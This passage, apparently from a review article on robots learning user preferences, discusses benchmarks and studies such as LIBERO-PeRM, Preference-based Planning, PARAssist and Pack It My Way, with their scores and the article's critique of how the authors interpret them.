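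Finally, Whitneck said that writing a full set of requests for each new situation would be a burden. She would rather describe where she is eating and then adjust the settings the robot suggests. To suggest them, the robot would have to learn from her past settings, which Jenamani and colleagues leave for future work.

It would then face the same difficulty as a robot that learns from pushes or demonstrations, because people choose settings for many reasons. Ko put the arm's resting position where he did because the robot kept losing track of his face. A robot that took this as his preference would keep using that position after someone had fixed the camera.

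### Do general robot models obey a stated preference?

FEAST can carry out only requests that fit its settings. A *vision-language-action model* produces the arm's movements directly from camera images and a written instruction, so a person can add any preference to the instruction. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these models follow such preferences.

The benchmark uses a simulated robot arm that moves household objects. The robot gets the preference in writing, for example "Preference: speed up", whereas the simulated patients described earlier hid their preferences from the feeding robot. The benchmark includes 37 preferences of three types. A *motion preference* concerns how the robot moves, such as keeping away from an object. A *skill preference* concerns how to do one step, such as picking up a mug by its handle. A *user profile* describes the person and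 affects which object or place the robot should choose. For example, if the person likes to protect table surfaces, the mug should go on a coaster.

Li and colleagues measure the task and the preference separately. *Task success* is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task. *Preference satisfaction* is

$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} I_n\, d_n$$

where $N$ is the number of trials, $I_n$ is 1 if the robot completed the task in trial $n$ and 0 if it didn't, and $d_n$ is a mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for following the preference. Suppose a robot completes three of four trials with marks of 1, ¾ and ¼, and fails the fourth. Its task success is 75 percent and its preference satisfaction is 2/4, or 50 percent. The failed trial adds nothing, even if the robot followed the preference perfectly before dropping the mug.

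The table shows the results for π0.5, the strongest of the six models before any training on preferences.

| Test of π0.5 | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training, motion preferences | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| No preference training, skill preferences | 100% | 25.0% |
| No preference training, user profiles | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Fine-tuned, all types, familiar layouts | 85.0% | 82.5% |
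| Fine-tuned, all types, unseen layouts | 37.5% | 28.4% |

The simplest explanation for the 24.4 percent score is that almost every successful trial earned the lowest mark above zero, not that the robot obeyed about one request in four. The score is exactly a quarter of the 97.5 percent success rate, and the score for skill preferences is exactly a quarter of 100. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' reading that the robot completed the tasks and ignored the preferences.

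On the user-profile part of the test, each of the six untrained models scored the same for task success as for satisfaction. A robot that puts the mug on the bare table seems to fail the task as well as the preference, so this part doesn't really separate the two.

The published overall satisfaction score of 37.9 percent for the untrained model must be wrong or calculated differently, because an average of the three types has to lie between 19.1 and 25.0 percent. If so, fine-tuning improved satisfaction by even more than the difference between the published overall scores.

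### What fine-tuning taught the robot

Li and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of the preferences. In familiar layouts, where the objects had moved only slightly, the robot then followed the preference almost every time it completed the task (satisfaction divided by success averaged 0.97).

In unseen layouts, the average mark for a completed task was still 0.76. Satisfaction fell to 28.4 percent mainly because the robot completed only 37.5 percent of the tasks. The robot seems to have kept much of what it had learned about the preferences but lost a lot of its ability to complete tasks. The tasks it completed may also have been the ones where the preference was easiest to follow.

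With the same number of demonstrations, the robot learned more from many layouts than from many repetitions in a few layouts. It also benefited from demonstrations of the same tasks in the same layouts without the preference, probably because the comparison shows which parts of the movement are due to the preference.

People often give a reason instead of naming a preference. One set of tests replaced "speed up" with "Guests will use them immediately", and a request to hold a mug by its handle with a remark that the mug had just come out of the microwave. The robot trained only on preferences reached 42.6 percent satisfaction on such prompts. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations raised this to 70.1 percent but lowered success on tasks with motion preferences from 90.0 to 66.9 percent.

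The robot had more trouble when the preference was incompatible with the task. It completed the task in 33.3 percent of trials, followed the preference in 29.2 percent, and did neither in the other 37.5 percent. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot notices the conflict or asks about it.

The benchmark also leaves out signals other than language, as well as preferences that change, that a robot would have to infer from past interactions, or that software can't score automatically. A high score therefore shows only that a robot can follow the kinds of preference it was trained on when someone states them. How comfortable a fork feels in the mouth would be hard to include, since nobody can score it without asking the person.

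### Inferring a rule and writing it down

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the part that LIBERO-PeRM leaves out. Its benchmark, Preference-based Planning, appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2026. A model sees three demonstrations by a simulated person. In a new room, it then gets a vague instruction, such as "Prepare an apple", and has to plan the actions that this person would want. Because the demonstrations contain several habits, the model also has to work out which one matters now.

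Of the benchmark's 290 preferences, 135 are rules about where things go or how to handle them, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge, and 80 concern the order of tasks. The other 75 concern details of a single action, such as how full to fill a cup.

Xu and colleagues score a plan by its *edit distance* from the correct one, which is the number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to fix it. The correct plans average 15.8 actions for placement and handling rules and 35.9 for ordering rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the demonstrations as video. GPT-5.5 received an exact written record of the objects and actions, so it did not have to identify them from video.

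| Edit distance (lower is better) | Gemini, placement and handling | GPT-5.5, placement and handling | Gemini, ordering | GPT-5.5, ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the demonstrations | 8.72 | 6.07 | 24.51 | 21.92 |
| Writes down the inferred preference first | 4.28 | 2.41 | 12.57 | 12.48 |
| Is told the correct preference | 0.16 | 0.14 | 10.24 | 9.77 |

For placement and handling rules, planning was almost perfect once the model had the preference, so nearly all the error came from failing to infer it. Having the model write down the preference before planning removed at least half of that error. For example, when the demonstrations showed someone washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing if it planned directly. It was much more likely to include the sink if it first wrote that the person goes there before using the knife.

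Part of the benefit comes from inferring the preference, even when the model doesn't write it down. When Xu and colleagues asked models to infer the preference silently and output only the plan, the plans improved considerably. They improved further when the models also wrote the preference down as a rule.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is inferring preferences, not planning, but their figures for ordering rules only partly support this. GPT-5.5's plan needed almost 10 corrections even when the model was told the rule, and fewer than three more when it had to infer the rule and write it down.

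They also checked how often the models named the right preference with and without the demonstrations. Demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 19 to 78 percent for ordering rules, but only from 82 to 92 percent for placement and handling rules. Either nearly everybody shares most of the placement and handling preferences, or the marking is lenient. A model that scores well by guessing what most people want may do badly for someone whose disability gives them unusual habits.

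Gemini's accuracy on ordering rules dropped from 68 percent in the room where the demonstrations took place to 52 percent in a new room, and GPT-5.5's dropped from 87 to 78 percent. Xu and colleagues suspect that models working from video partly learn what the room looks like instead of the rule.

Of the 290 preferences, the 75 about details of single actions are probably the most relevant to someone being fed, because they are closest to how fast or how gently the robot should move. The main experiments don't include them. Written instructions can fully express a preference like "wash fruit before cutting it", but "be gentle" gives the robot little information about how many newtons of force to use.

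Another advantage of a written rule is that the person can read it and say if it's wrong. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because its demonstrations were synthetic and there was nobody to ask. Xu and colleagues also gave the model the relevant demonstrations, whereas a household robot would first have to find them among weeks of memories.

### Vague requests

Someone who says "help me with the laundry" leaves out even more than the person who expected dark roast without asking for it. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), the robot infers what they left out by comparing what the person does alone with what they ask the robot to do.

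A model that interprets images and text rates each of these tasks as low, medium or high on 15 physical and mental demands, such as bending, heavy lifting and memory. A simple statistical classifier then learns which demands tend to come with a request for help. It retrains before each new request on the past seven days, so it can follow changes in the person's condition. When a vague request arrives, the robot lists up to 10 possible tasks and scores each one:

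$$\text{overall score} = \text{relevance} \times \text{preference}$$

Relevance measures how well the task fits the situation and what the person has been doing. Preference is the classifier's estimate of how likely the person is to want help, given the task's demands. Suppose fetching the detergent has a relevance of 0.9 but a preference of 0.3, because the person usually carries things without help. Picking up a sock has a relevance of 0.7 and a preference of 0.9, because they always ask for help with bending. Multiplying relevance by preference gives 0.27 for the detergent and 0.63 for the sock, so the robot offers to pick up the sock, but the person makes the final choice.

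PARAssist assumes that people want to keep doing the things they do themselves. This reverses the assumption behind PIE, the method from the pizza study, which used people's own actions as a guide to what they wanted from the robot. PARAssist's assumption would suit Candon, who loves to cook and wants help with the dishes, but it would be wrong for someone who carries heavy baskets because they don't like to ask for help.

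Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on videos of a user who consistently asked for one kind of help in each scenario, either reaching up, bending down or heavy lifting. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the robot's top two suggestions involved that kind of help and contributed to starting the washing machine. Without the preference score, neither suggestion offered the right kind of help in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials.

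The patterns in the videos were much clearer than most people's habits, and there has been no user study yet. The robot also took about a minute to produce its suggestions. A faster setting cut this to 20 to 24 seconds but reduced good trials from 29 to 25.

### Who is listening

What people say also depends on who or what they are talking to. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) asked 12 people to correct a robot arm packing objects into a container. In one condition, participants spoke to a human expert who steered the arm remotely. In the other, they spoke to a voice agent that turned their words into a target position.

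The tasks involved protecting fragile items, packing tightly or loosely, and keeping related items together. In each, the robot first placed an object its own way and the participant corrected it. The researchers then rearranged the other objects, and the robot had to apply the correction to the new arrangement. It stored each correction as a direction and distance from other objects, such as 3 centimetres to the right of a particular item.

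Participants gave the voice agent shorter and less detailed instructions than they gave the human expert, yet the agent did about as well in two of the three tasks. They found the two similarly easy to use, but more of them considered the human reliable.

The comparison can't show whether talking to a machine makes people say less. People could guide the expert continuously until they were happy with the placement, but they could give the voice agent only one instruction, in a limited vocabulary. The agent matched keywords to fixed actions without a language model, so it couldn't have made use of long explanations.

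The voice agent also set a fixed distance for "tightly" and another for "loosely", and used them for everyone. Two people who both say "tightly" may want different gaps. A human expert can account for this by closing the gap until the person says stop.
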